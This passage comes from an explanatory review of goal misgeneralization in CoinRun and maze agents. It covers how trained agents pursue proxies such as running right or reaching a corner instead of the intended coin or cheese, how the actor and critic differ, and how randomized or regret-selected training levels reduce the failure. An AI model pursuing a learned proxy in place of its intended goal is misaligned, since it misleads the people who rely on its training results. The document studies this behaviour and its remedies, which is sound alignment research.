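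In one set of trials, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin would normally have been, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. So the misplaced coin, the only change, hardly affected the policy. Any amount of help improved the score, but asking at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain, probably because random requests came earlier in the level.

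Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper programs on relocated-coin levels to decide when the second agent should take over. One received the game's image, and the other received only the first agent's internal summary of the image, taken from the second-to-last layer of that agent's policy network. The helper with the image switched to the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the internal summary switched 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges.

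Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence suggests this but does not establish it. Both helpers performed very well, so even if the layer held a faint trace of the coin, using it would have done little to improve the helper that relied on ledges. A more direct check would be to train a classifier to tell from the same layer whether a coin is on the screen.

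This appears to be the latest rerun of the relocated-coin test. Publications from 2025 and 2026 mostly cite the result or study the wider problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun as an example of an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, and describes the agent as going to the end of the level "regardless". That is accurate about the agent's direction but omits the many coins it hits on the way. The maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not use CoinRun. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the training procedure predicts the goal an agent will pursue, using agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The evidence on CoinRun itself still comes from the experiments of 2021 to 2024.

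### Does the coin have a small effect?

Langosco and colleagues also estimated a baseline for a policy that ignored coins, based on how often an agent would capture an invisible "coin". Their agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Taken at face value, this suggests that seeing the coin attracted the agent slightly, whereas Shah's group found almost no effect.

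| Study | What the researchers compared the agent with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | A policy that treats the coin as invisible | Fewer misses than the baseline |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | The same agent with the coin invisible | Nearly identical rewards |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A scripted right-mover | 3.63 points more coins than the baseline |

The disagreement may come from how levels where the agent dies or gets stuck are counted. Suppose a coin-blind agent plays 100 relocated-coin levels. It hits the coin by accident on 58, reaches the end without it on 36, and dies or gets stuck on the other 6. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its rate of goal misgeneralization is 36%, because the last 6 don't count. If the baseline instead includes every level without a capture, it is 42%, and the agent appears to beat it by six points although the coin had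 no influence on the agent. This is only a possibility, because Langosco and colleagues define the baseline by its capture rate and do not explain how it treats deaths. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their score was quite different from the earlier one, and a coauthor of the earlier paper confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines.

The agents themselves may also differ, since training method, memory, number of levels and luck all varied between the two groups. A weak attraction to coins would not be surprising, because every successful training episode ended with the character closing in on one, and a network could have learned to adjust its last few steps to the coin's position. When jbkjr and Langosco examined the internals of OpenAI's model on relocated-coin levels, they found several features that responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws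 or coloured ground. They judged that the model was sensitive to the coin in some way but could not tell how, and a network can detect an object without using it to decide where to move.

A paired version of the invisible-coin test could settle the question. The Procgen game adds no randomness of its own, so an experimenter could run the same agent twice on the same level, with the coin in the same place and the same random numbers for choosing actions, but draw the coin in only one run. The two runs would be identical until the coin came into view, and any later difference would be due to seeing it. Counting all three endings for each pair would remove the ambiguity about deaths, and repeating the test with agents from both training methods would show whether the two groups differed.

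It would also help to put some coins where a right-runner rarely goes, such as on a side platform above the main route. There h would be close to zero, so even a few successes would be informative. None of this would take much computing, since each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

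## Did the agent learn to move right, or to reach the wall?

The relocated-coin tests show that the agents weren't heading for the coin, but they don't show whether the agents had learned to reach the wall or just to move right. Moving the coin leaves the wall at the right end of the level, so an agent with either goal would run right until it hit the wall.

Langosco and colleagues ran two further experiments to distinguish these possibilities. In one, they compared the critic's predictions for images with and without a coin. In the other, they let the character walk through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest at the wall, but the actor kept moving right past it.

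### What raises the critic's prediction

Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's predictions over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

A critic that had learned the coin's value would have made different predictions. It should predict more reward when a coin appears in the middle of a level, since the coin is only a few steps away. It should predict much less when the coin is missing at the end wall, because an agent that stays there will get no reward. A missing coin in the middle of a level should have little effect on the prediction, because the coin is normally still off-screen.

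| Image | Seen in ordinary training? | Critic that follows the coin | Critic that follows the level end | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-level, no coin | Yes | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Mid-level, coin | No | High | Lower | About the same as without the coin |
| Level end, coin | Yes | High | High | High |
| Level end, no coin | No | Near zero | High | About the same as with the coin |

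The end of the level determines where both the wall and the coin are placed, so the critic can predict reward from the wall as long as nobody moves or removes either one. If the critic's prediction depended on the coin, adding or removing one should have changed it. The results suggest that the prediction depended on the wall, or on something else that appears only at the end of a level.

These averages could still hide a small effect of the coin, because the images also differ in their hazards and in how far the character has to go. A more sensitive test changes one thing in an image and keeps the rest the same. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with a PPO critic trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They added and removed the diamond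 and the pickaxe in otherwise identical situations. In 95.61% of cases, the critic's prediction was highest when both were present.

So a PPO critic can learn when an object is worth something. One likely reason for the difference is that a Crafter agent can find a diamond before it has the pickaxe, whereas a CoinRun agent never reaches an end wall without a coin beside it. The Crafter critic also relied on a proxy where one was available. The agent had no memory of what it had already achieved, and Naderi and colleagues found that its critic used the items the agent was carrying to judge how much reward was left. Swapping in the items from late in a game lowered the critic's prediction for both early and late scenes in 89.1% of the pairs of episodes they tested.

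### What the attribution maps add

Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps to find out which part of the image mattered at the end of a level. These maps show how much the critic's prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out in both ordinary and relocated-coin levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out only occasionally. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the maps didn't rule out some influence from the coin.

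They also ignored whether a pixel pushed the prediction up or down, because the signs were hard to make sense of. Buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes appeared to raise the predicted reward. *Understanding RL Vision* reports the same problem and suggests that it arises because some features of the game always occur together. Suppose the prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. If the coin adds a points and the wall adds b, the critic is accurate whenever

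a + b = 2.

The coin and the wall could add 1 point each, or the coin could add 3 and the wall subtract 1. The coin could also add nothing and the wall 2, which is close to what the 950 images suggest. Ordinary levels can't distinguish these three critics because their predictions are identical there. Removing the coin would lower the prediction by 1 point in the first case, 3 in the second and 0 in the third, so that test directly measures *a*, the coin's contribution.

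A map of this kind is also only a guide to what would happen if a whole object disappeared, because that would change many pixels at once. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work by Atrey and colleagues, who found that such maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour without experiments that change the scene. Langosco's group had such an experiment for the coin, in the 950 images. They report no matching test that erased only the wall, so the evidence that the critic followed the wall in particular is weaker than the evidence that it didn't follow the coin.

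### Detecting a coin is different from pursuing it

The network that Hilton and colleagues studied detected coins, although the same published model ran past coins that had been relocated. It also had separate features for long and short walls. Coins usually raised the critic's prediction. The network once falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one timestep.

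Langosco's group reported in 2021 that they had applied Hilton's tools to that model on levels where the coin had been moved, and found that the coin generally no longer raised the prediction. Hilton suggested that the coin feature might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or that the later layers might give that feature less weight there. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.

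A feature that affects the critic may have no effect on the actor. One way to check is to disable the feature and see whether the agent plays differently. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to disable its buzzsaw feature, and the share of levels that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, so the agent was clearly using that feature to choose its actions. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They report no such edit for coins. If the agent simply runs right, disabling its coin feature should hardly affect how it plays.

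*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) applies a related method to an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity with and without the cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference during play made the agent ignore the cheese. They also found a difference that strengthened the agent's tendency to move towards the top-right corner. The same method could show whether the coin or the wall attracts a CoinRun agent at all.

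No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with an agent that runs past relocated coins. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines what five CoinRun agents attend to, but those agents played only 10 levels. Hilton's group had much more trouble finding meaningful features in an agent that had largely memorized its 100 training levels, so results from 10 levels are probably weak evidence about an agent trained on 100,000.

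### A wall the character can walk through

Langosco and colleagues tested the actor by making the end wall permeable. In the causal diagram, the wall can affect the agent's path by physically blocking the character or because the policy responds to seeing it. Making the wall permeable removes only the blocking. The invisible-coin test did the opposite, as it hid the coin but left it in place.

An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshoots. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. If the 114 arrivals were independent, the true rate of this behavior is very likely above 97%. However, this rate is based on counting arrivals, so it is weak evidence of how much separately trained agents might differ.

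In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked around timestep 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The actor then moved the character away from the spot where the critic's prediction was highest.

Langosco and colleagues say that the critic learned a location proxy, the goal of reaching a particular kind of place, and that the actor learned a directional proxy, the goal of moving in a particular direction. One of their maze agents also learned a location proxy. They trained it with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. Moving only up and right would not get an agent through most mazes, because the route often doubles back.

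The 2021 account mostly described the CoinRun agent's goal as getting to the end of the level, although it also listed "move right" as a simple rule the agent might have learned. The 2022 paper, which reports the permeable-wall experiment, settled on "move right". *Goal Misgeneralization* and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* both describe the goal as reaching the end of the level. That fairly describes the agent's behavior when the wall is solid, but it doesn't fit an agent that walks through the wall and keeps going.

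Readings other than "move right" are still possible. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never had to learn what to do at the wall, and a policy that aimed for the wall might never have learned to stop there. The agent didn't turn back, which counts against this reading, but an agent that had never seen the wall behind it might not recognize it from that side. An agent trying to reach the furthest point on the right would also go through the wall.

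A further test could start the character in the middle of a level, between two familiar-looking end walls, and vary which one is closer. An agent that learned to move right should go right every time, whereas one that learned to reach the wall should sometimes go left. The left wall would have to look the same as the right one, because the wall features that Hilton's group identified respond to left-facing walls.

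### How the actor can come to differ from its critic

Training scores each of the actor's actions by its advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic predicted. In its simplest form,

A = r + 0.999 × V(next image) − V(current image),

where r is the reward at that timestep and V is the critic's prediction. Langosco's group used a version that combines these differences over several timesteps.

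Suppose a skilled agent is 100 timesteps from the coin. An accurate critic predicts 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05 points. The agent's next action could lead to three outcomes:

- A step to the right leaves 99 timesteps to go. This is what the critic expected, so the advantage is 0.
- A step to the left leaves 101 timesteps to go. The advantage is about −0.02.
- A jump into lava ends the episode with no reward. The advantage is about −9.05.

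The actor learns from these differences, not directly from where the critic's prediction is high. In ordinary levels, the character always approaches the end from the left, so a high prediction at the end trains the actor to go right. It doesn't train the actor to stop there, because the episode is over by then. A policy that goes right by default and uses the image mainly to avoid hazards can do well on every training level.

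Detecting the end of the level is more useful for the critic's predictions than for choosing a direction. Moving right is almost always best, but the correct prediction rises as the character gets closer to the coin, and the end wall is a reliable sign that the coin is near.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) found a similar division of labour in agents trained on Procgen games. It compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared their image-processing layers with agents in which each had its own. Compared with the shared layers, the critic's own layers held 35% more information about which level the agent was playing and 48% less about which action it had taken. The actor's own layers held 20% less information about the level and 23% more about the action.

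The actor and critic in Langosco's agents shared image-processing layers, so they could not have specialized in quite this way. They probably diverged in the separate layers on top. If so, the actor also had access to the information about the wall that the critic used, but didn't use it to decide where to stop.

Language models can show a similar gap between the information they hold and the actions they choose. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple readout to identify the best move in a grid-navigation task from a model's internal activity. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the readout was right but the model chose a worse move. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. These models had no critic, so only the general pattern is comparable.

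A better critic might not have fixed the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The equation a + b = 2 shows why this is possible in CoinRun. On ordinary levels, a critic that bases its predictions on the coin predicts the same values as one that uses the wall, so the actor gets the same advantages from either. The choice of critic could still affect the actor through the layers they share, but the advantages would not steer the actor towards the coin.

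## Why does a small share of randomized levels remove most of the proxy?

To find out how persistent the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on mixtures of levels. They placed the coin at random, as in the relocated-coin test, in a fraction p of the training levels (the randomized share) and followed the ordinary placement rule in the rest. With a randomized share of just 2%, agents ran to the end without the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further.

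Unlike the agents in the earlier tests, these agents had met relocated coins in training. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to collect such coins from a small share of its levels, not that it can work out the intended goal in a setting it has never seen. In a training set of 100,000 levels, even 2% is 2,000 levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with a similar network on only 2,000 ordinary levels, the agents completed about 91% of levels they had not seen. An agent can therefore learn most of the game from 2,000 levels, and the agents trained with 2% randomized levels had another 98,000 on which to practise running and jumping.

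Langosco's group plotted the rates but did not state them in the text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the experiment included no shares between 0 and 2%, so a much smaller share might have worked too.

### Two placement rules in one training set

The placement rule K never varies in ordinary training, but mixing in randomized levels makes it vary. On most levels C = E, and on the rest the coin is elsewhere. Touch and Finish now differ in some training episodes, and the reward is still 10 × Touch, so an agent that reaches the end without the coin gets no reward.

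Randomizing the coin's position in a small share of episodes hardly changes the correlation between that position, C, and the level's end, E. In the earlier example with levels ending at 20, 35 and 50, if 2% of episodes put the coin at a random fraction of the level's length, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.97. Those few episodes matter because they are the only ones in which the two goals can earn different rewards.

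With p = 0, the reward cannot favor the coin over the end of the level, however long training lasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization. Any p above zero, even one level in a million, removes the ambiguity in principle, so we also have to show that 2% provides a strong enough signal.

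### What an agent loses by ignoring the coin

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a right-runner survives every level and touches a relocated coin by accident at a rate h. Ignoring the discount, the average reward it loses per episode is

10 × p × (1 − h).

If p = 0.02 and h = 0.55, which is close to the scripted right-mover's rate, the right-runner loses 0.09 points and scores 9.91 out of 10.

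That is a weak incentive. The best agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on unlimited levels in 2018 failed about 1.7% of new levels, an average loss of 0.17 points per level. An agent could therefore lose more by occasionally falling into lava than by ignoring every relocated coin. Similarly, the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that if training can stop 2% short of the best possible score, it can end with a policy that pursues the proxy on every randomized level.

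The average score understates how much of the training data comes from missed coins. An agent that misses the coin can wait at the end wall until the limit of 1,000 timesteps. Suppose all other episodes last 100 timesteps. Missed coins account for 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of episodes, and their share of the timesteps is

(0.009 × 1,000) / (0.009 × 1,000 + 0.991 × 100) ≈ 8%.

PPO learns from timesteps, so the share of timesteps from episodes with a missed coin matters more than the share of such episodes. In Langosco and colleagues' settings, each pass over newly collected data used eight batches of 2,048 timesteps, or 16,384 in total. On average, about 1,360 of those would come from episodes with a missed coin.

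Most of these timesteps show the end wall with no coin and no reward to come, a situation that ordinary training leaves out. A critic that predicts almost 10 points whenever it detects the wall would be wrong hundreds of times in one episode, so it has to take the coin into account.

Once the critic's predictions depend on the coin, the actor gets a much clearer signal. Suppose the agent approaches a relocated coin that it has a 55% chance of touching, and gets no reward if it misses. An accurate critic predicts about 5.5 points, so touching the coin has an advantage of about +4.5 and missing it about −5.5. Standing still for one timestep in an ordinary level has an advantage of only about −0.01. Relocated coins are rare, but each one can change the policy far more than a typical step.

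This account explains how randomizing 2% of levels could have a large effect, but it doesn't predict that 2% is enough. If p were 0.2%, the lost reward would be 0.009 points and missed coins would fill about 0.9% of the timesteps. The arithmetic doesn't show whether an agent would learn from that. The 8% figure also depends on the assumed episode length, and it falls once the agent starts collecting more coins. Langosco and colleagues did not report how the critic's predictions changed with the share of randomized levels, so the steps from critic to actor remain a hypothesis.

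### Moving the coin a short way in many levels

A level designer can vary how often and how far the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues moved it to any position in a few levels. Shah's group moved it a short way in most levels, by placing it in the last 20% of each level. Their agent collected coins anywhere in the level.

The coin was at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability, so it was short of the end in two-thirds of the training levels. If h were again 0.55, an agent that ignored the coin would lose 10 × ⅔ × 0.45 = 3 points per episode, more than 30 times the loss at p = 0.02. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to respond to the coin, even though the coin was never far from the end.

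The agent could also collect coins near the start, which is harder to explain because eight of the eleven test positions, from 0% to 70%, were outside the training range. The agent's limited view probably helped. It doesn't show how far through the level the character is, so coins in the new positions may have looked similar to those in training. In a long level, for example, a coin at the 80% mark can appear with no end wall in sight, much as a coin at the 30% mark would.

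The shape of the level also helped. A character running right passes every part of the level, so an agent that runs right and takes the coin when it appears earns the full reward on all the training levels, even when the coin is near the start. Training on randomized levels can therefore leave the habit of running right in place and only has to add a response to the coin, which is an arrow from C to the agent's path in the causal diagram.

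### Why the same approach worked less well in a maze

Langosco and colleagues tried a similar experiment in Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese. They trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Then they tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but location remained a proxy unless the region was quite large.

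A plausible explanation for this failure is that a mouse could go to the upper right region first and then look for the cheese there. That policy works on every training level, however often the cheese moves within the region. But if the cheese is in the lower left, the mouse goes to the wrong part of the maze and may never come near it. Rarity can't explain the failure, because the cheese was often away from the exact corner once the region had more than a few squares.

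The picture in Maze also shows the whole maze, so the network can easily tell where the upper right region is. In CoinRun, the scrolling picture hides the equivalent information. The two experiments also differ in training method, memory and number of levels. Running the last-20% test with Langosco's training setup would show how much these differences matter, but nobody appears to have done it.

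CoinRun-Platforms is a looser comparison. Its coins are scattered, so an agent that only ran right would probably miss many of them. Cobbe and colleagues found that training leveled off after about 6 billion timesteps, at an average score of 20 per level. They judged the trained agent reasonably near optimal and noted that it explored levels well.

This suggests that scattering coins teaches an agent to look for them, but many other differences could also explain the result. The levels are larger than CoinRun's, the network has memory, and training lasted much longer. Each coin also gives an immediate reward, so the agent gets feedback well before it finishes a level. Cobbe and colleagues did not train on a version of this game with all the coins at the far right, so the effect of scattering alone is unknown.

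### When ordinary training needs more than 2%

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares than Langosco's group did, in three maze games of their own. Each game has ordinary levels, where a proxy works about as well as the true goal, and distinguishing levels, where it usually doesn't. All three games use a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees the whole grid.

- Cheese in the Corner is the corner example from before. The mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner on ordinary levels and anywhere on distinguishing ones.
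- In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse again gets 1 point for the cheese. Ordinary levels have the cheese and a dish in the same place, and distinguishing levels place them separately. The proxy is to go to the dish, and reaching either object ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets 1 point for each chest it opens, and every chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

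The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and tested them on distinguishing levels. Their baseline was domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents in much the same way.

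In both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the threshold was about 1%. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and often achieved the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

The share of timesteps doesn't explain why Cheese in the Corner needed more distinguishing levels than CoinRun. Its episodes last at most 128 timesteps. About 18% of ordinary levels run to that limit because walls cut off the cheese. Suppose a solved level takes 15 timesteps and the agent misses the cheese on every distinguishing level, so those run to the limit too. If 2% of levels were distinguishing, they would take up about 7% of the timesteps, close to the 8% for CoinRun. But ordinary training in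 Cheese in the Corner needed a share of about 10% of levels.

The proxy's prominence in the agent's observations seems to matter more. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When the researchers used one grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more copies of the dish grid made the agent much more likely to pursue the dish. The reward was the same in every version, so the required share of distinguishing levels can't depend on the reward alone.

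Longer training helped only slightly. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million timesteps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion timesteps of domain randomization worked less well than 200 million timesteps of most of the regret-based methods described below.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives another example of a proxy that persists despite some contrary evidence. In the game Monster Gridworld, an agent earns points for apples and uses shields as protection from monsters. Shah's group trained one agent on episodes of only 25 timesteps, during which monsters were almost always present. The agent ate some apples and never got a reward for picking up a shield, but in longer test episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-timestep episodes, which included periods without monsters,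 mostly switched to apples.

The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one colored shape and then, in many cases, a second. After the second stage, the agents still favored features of the first object. When the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents learned to value the new object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. If CoinRun agents behave similarly, mixing in relocated coins from the start could work better than adding them after an agent has learned to run right. No published CoinRun experiment appears to have compared the two.

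The experiments can now be compared by how often and how far the target moved:

| Experiment | How often the target moved in training | How far it moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | 2% of levels | Anywhere accessible | Far fewer missed coins |
| *Goal Misgeneralization*, CoinRun | About two-thirds of levels | Up to 20% of the level's length | Collected coins anywhere |
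| Langosco and colleagues, Maze | Most levels, once the region was large enough | Within the upper right region | Proxy lasted until the region was quite large |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Cheese in the Corner | 0.001% to 10% of levels | Anywhere | Ordinary training needed about 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested both limits together in Cheese in the Corner, making distinguishing levels rare and keeping the cheese within a region around the corner. Ordinary training scored poorly for every region size, even when the region covered the whole maze. Moving the target further from the corner doesn't solve the problem when distinguishing levels are too rare.

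### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer can make rare levels count for more by training the agent on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues pick these levels by their regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's expected score. An agent that is skilled at running right has no regret on an ordinary CoinRun level, because it gets the full 10 points. If it has a 30% chance of hitting a relocated coin, its expected score is 3 and its regret is 7. A program that selects high-regret levels would therefore choose the relocated-coin level even if the designer had not identified the proxy.

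The ideal version of this method is called minimax expected regret. It seeks the policy whose regret is smallest on the levels that are worst for it:

minimize over policies [maximum over level mixtures (expected regret)].

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret protects against goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it faces after training. A policy within ε of the best average score can still do badly on levels that were rare in training.

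The guarantee is weaker for a game like CoinRun, where the agent sees only part of the level. An agent that can't see the coin may have to guess which way to go, so no policy can be perfect on every level. The theorem for such games adds a term for regret that no policy can avoid. If some levels have a lot of unavoidable regret, training that focuses on the worst case provides little incentive to fix smaller mistakes on other levels.

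The researchers tested two practical methods. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret in a buffer of 4,096 levels. The agent learns only from this buffer. The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the buffer.

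Both methods require knowing the best possible score on a level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which is practical in a small maze, and estimating it from the highest score the agent had achieved on that level.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact scores was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. Prioritized replay with estimated scores was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. Even successful agents sometimes did badly at particular cheese positions.

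In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the best score on record. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score by chance. The best score on record is then too low, and so is the estimated regret. CoinRun might be easier in this respect, since an agent that runs right often hits relocated coins by accident. One hit would set the best score at 10, so later misses would register as regret. No published study appears to have tried this in CoinRun.

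Choosing the levels with the lowest scores, instead of the highest regret, did not work. The adversary, the program that picks the levels, filled its buffer with mazes that no agent could solve. These mazes made up about 80% of the buffer for most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because the best possible score on an unsolvable level is zero, so the agent's regret there is also zero.

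None of these methods would help if they could only choose among ordinary CoinRun seeds, which all put the coin at the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same limit in their games, but also tested a version of ACCEL that could change anything that separates the two goals, such as the position of the cheese. That version prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. The equivalent in CoinRun would be a program that can change C independently of E. Its designers would have to make the coin's position adjustable, but they would not have to guess that agents will run right.

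These methods would also need a reward that stays correct wherever the coin is placed, which CoinRun has because touching the coin always earns 10 points. They also take more computing time. In the two cheese games, a training run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 minutes for domain randomization.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They propose a measure based on negative advantages, which occur when actions turn out worse than the critic predicted. In their experiments it outperformed existing estimates, and combining it with a new way of generating levels improved results further. A missed coin would produce a large negative advantage only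 if the critic had already learned to value the coin. If the critic still predicted reward from the end wall, the error would appear later, when the character reached the wall and received no reward.

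## Is "confounding" the right name for what went wrong?

"Confounding" describes the critic's failure much better than the actor's. It fits the critic because the level end determines where both the wall and the coin go in the causal diagram, and the critic predicted reward at the end wall. The actor moved right, which did bring the character to the coin in training.

### What statisticians mean by confounding

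Confounding is one way to get a causal effect wrong. If an exposure A and an outcome Y have a common cause, they can vary together even if A does not affect Y, so the association between them generally differs from the effect of A on Y. Many epidemiologists call this bias confounding, according to the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). For example, a drop in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and helps bring storms, so someone could wrongly conclude from weather records that the needle causes storms.

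VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) define confounding formally in *On the definition of a confounder*. Y_a is the outcome that would follow if someone set the exposure A to a. There is no confounding if Y_a is independent of A, meaning that the cases that received an exposure would have responded to it just as the other cases would. In a causal diagram, a common cause of A and Y creates a backdoor path, a path from A to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into A. Comparing only cases that match on a suitable set of earlier variables blocks such paths and removes the confounding.

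The noun "confounder" is less settled. VanderWeele and Shpitser checked six definitions from the literature against two requirements: controlling for every confounder should remove the confounding, and controlling for each one should help remove or reduce it in some context. Only one definition met both. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) also describes the meanings of "confounder", "common cause" and "confounding" as diverse and vague. Still, the formal definition requires an exposure and an outcome, and whether "confounding" fits CoinRun depends on which exposure we choose.

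### The wall predicts reward without causing it

When the character is at position 33 in the example level that ends at position 35, the end wall is two units ahead and the reward is moments away. At the same position in the level that ends at 50, neither is near. Seeing the wall therefore predicts an imminent reward.

Now build a wall at 35 in the longer level and leave its coin at 50. The new wall brings no reward, and it may even keep the character from reaching the coin. If we instead remove the wall from the shorter level and leave the coin, the reward still arrives. The association between wall and reward comes from a backdoor path:

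wall ← E → coin → Touch → reward.

This is confounding in the strict sense, with E as the common cause. Reaching the end is similar, since it also predicts the reward without causing it.

A critic only has to predict reward, and the wall is a good predictor while the placement rule holds. The 950-image comparison suggests that the critic trained by Langosco and colleagues relied on something at the end of the level and hardly at all on the coin. Its predictions failed when the coin was moved because the wall had never produced the reward.

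### Moving right did lead to the coin

For the actor, the exposure is the choice to move right at a given timestep, and the outcome is touching the coin. The association follows the arrows forward, from the action to the path, to Touch and to the reward, so it doesn't require a common cause. Forcing the character to step right instead of left on an ordinary level would usually bring it closer to the coin.

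Training resembled a randomized experiment because Langosco and colleagues' agents picked each action at random, with probabilities that depended only on the current picture. Among timesteps with the same picture and policy, nothing else about the level could influence the choice, so no hidden variable could affect both the action and the reward. The agents correctly learned that moving right was generally better than moving left in the levels they trained on.

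On a relocated-coin level, stepping right helps while the coin is ahead but takes the character further away once the coin is behind. Epidemiologists call this effect modification, meaning that the effect of an exposure depends on a third variable. *Causal Inference* treats it separately from confounding and points out that ordinary causal diagrams show it poorly. CoinRun's diagram, for example, has the same arrows whether moving right helps or harms.

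### The training levels lack the necessary variation

The usual remedy for confounding is to hold the common cause fixed. An analyst would collect levels that all end at 35, then compare those with the coin at 35 to those with the coin elsewhere. Ordinary CoinRun has no levels of the second kind:

P(C = 35 | E = 35) = 1.

Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, calls the missing requirement positivity. Within every group of cases that match on the control variables, each exposure must have a probability above zero. The requirement can fail by chance, when a possible combination is missing from the data, or deterministically, when the combination cannot occur. Bulbulia's example of the latter is a hysterectomy in a biological male. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* describes the causal effect in such cases as undefined.

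Positivity fails deterministically in CoinRun, since no ordinary seed can produce a level that ends at position 35 with the coin at position 12. The effect is still well defined, because a programmer can easily build such a level.

A causal diagram usually can't show that positivity fails. *Causal Inference* makes an exception for an exposure that is completely determined by an earlier variable, and draws the arrow between them in bold. The arrow from E to C would be bold in ordinary CoinRun. Without the bold arrow, the diagram would also fit a generator that usually put the coin near the end but sometimes in the middle.

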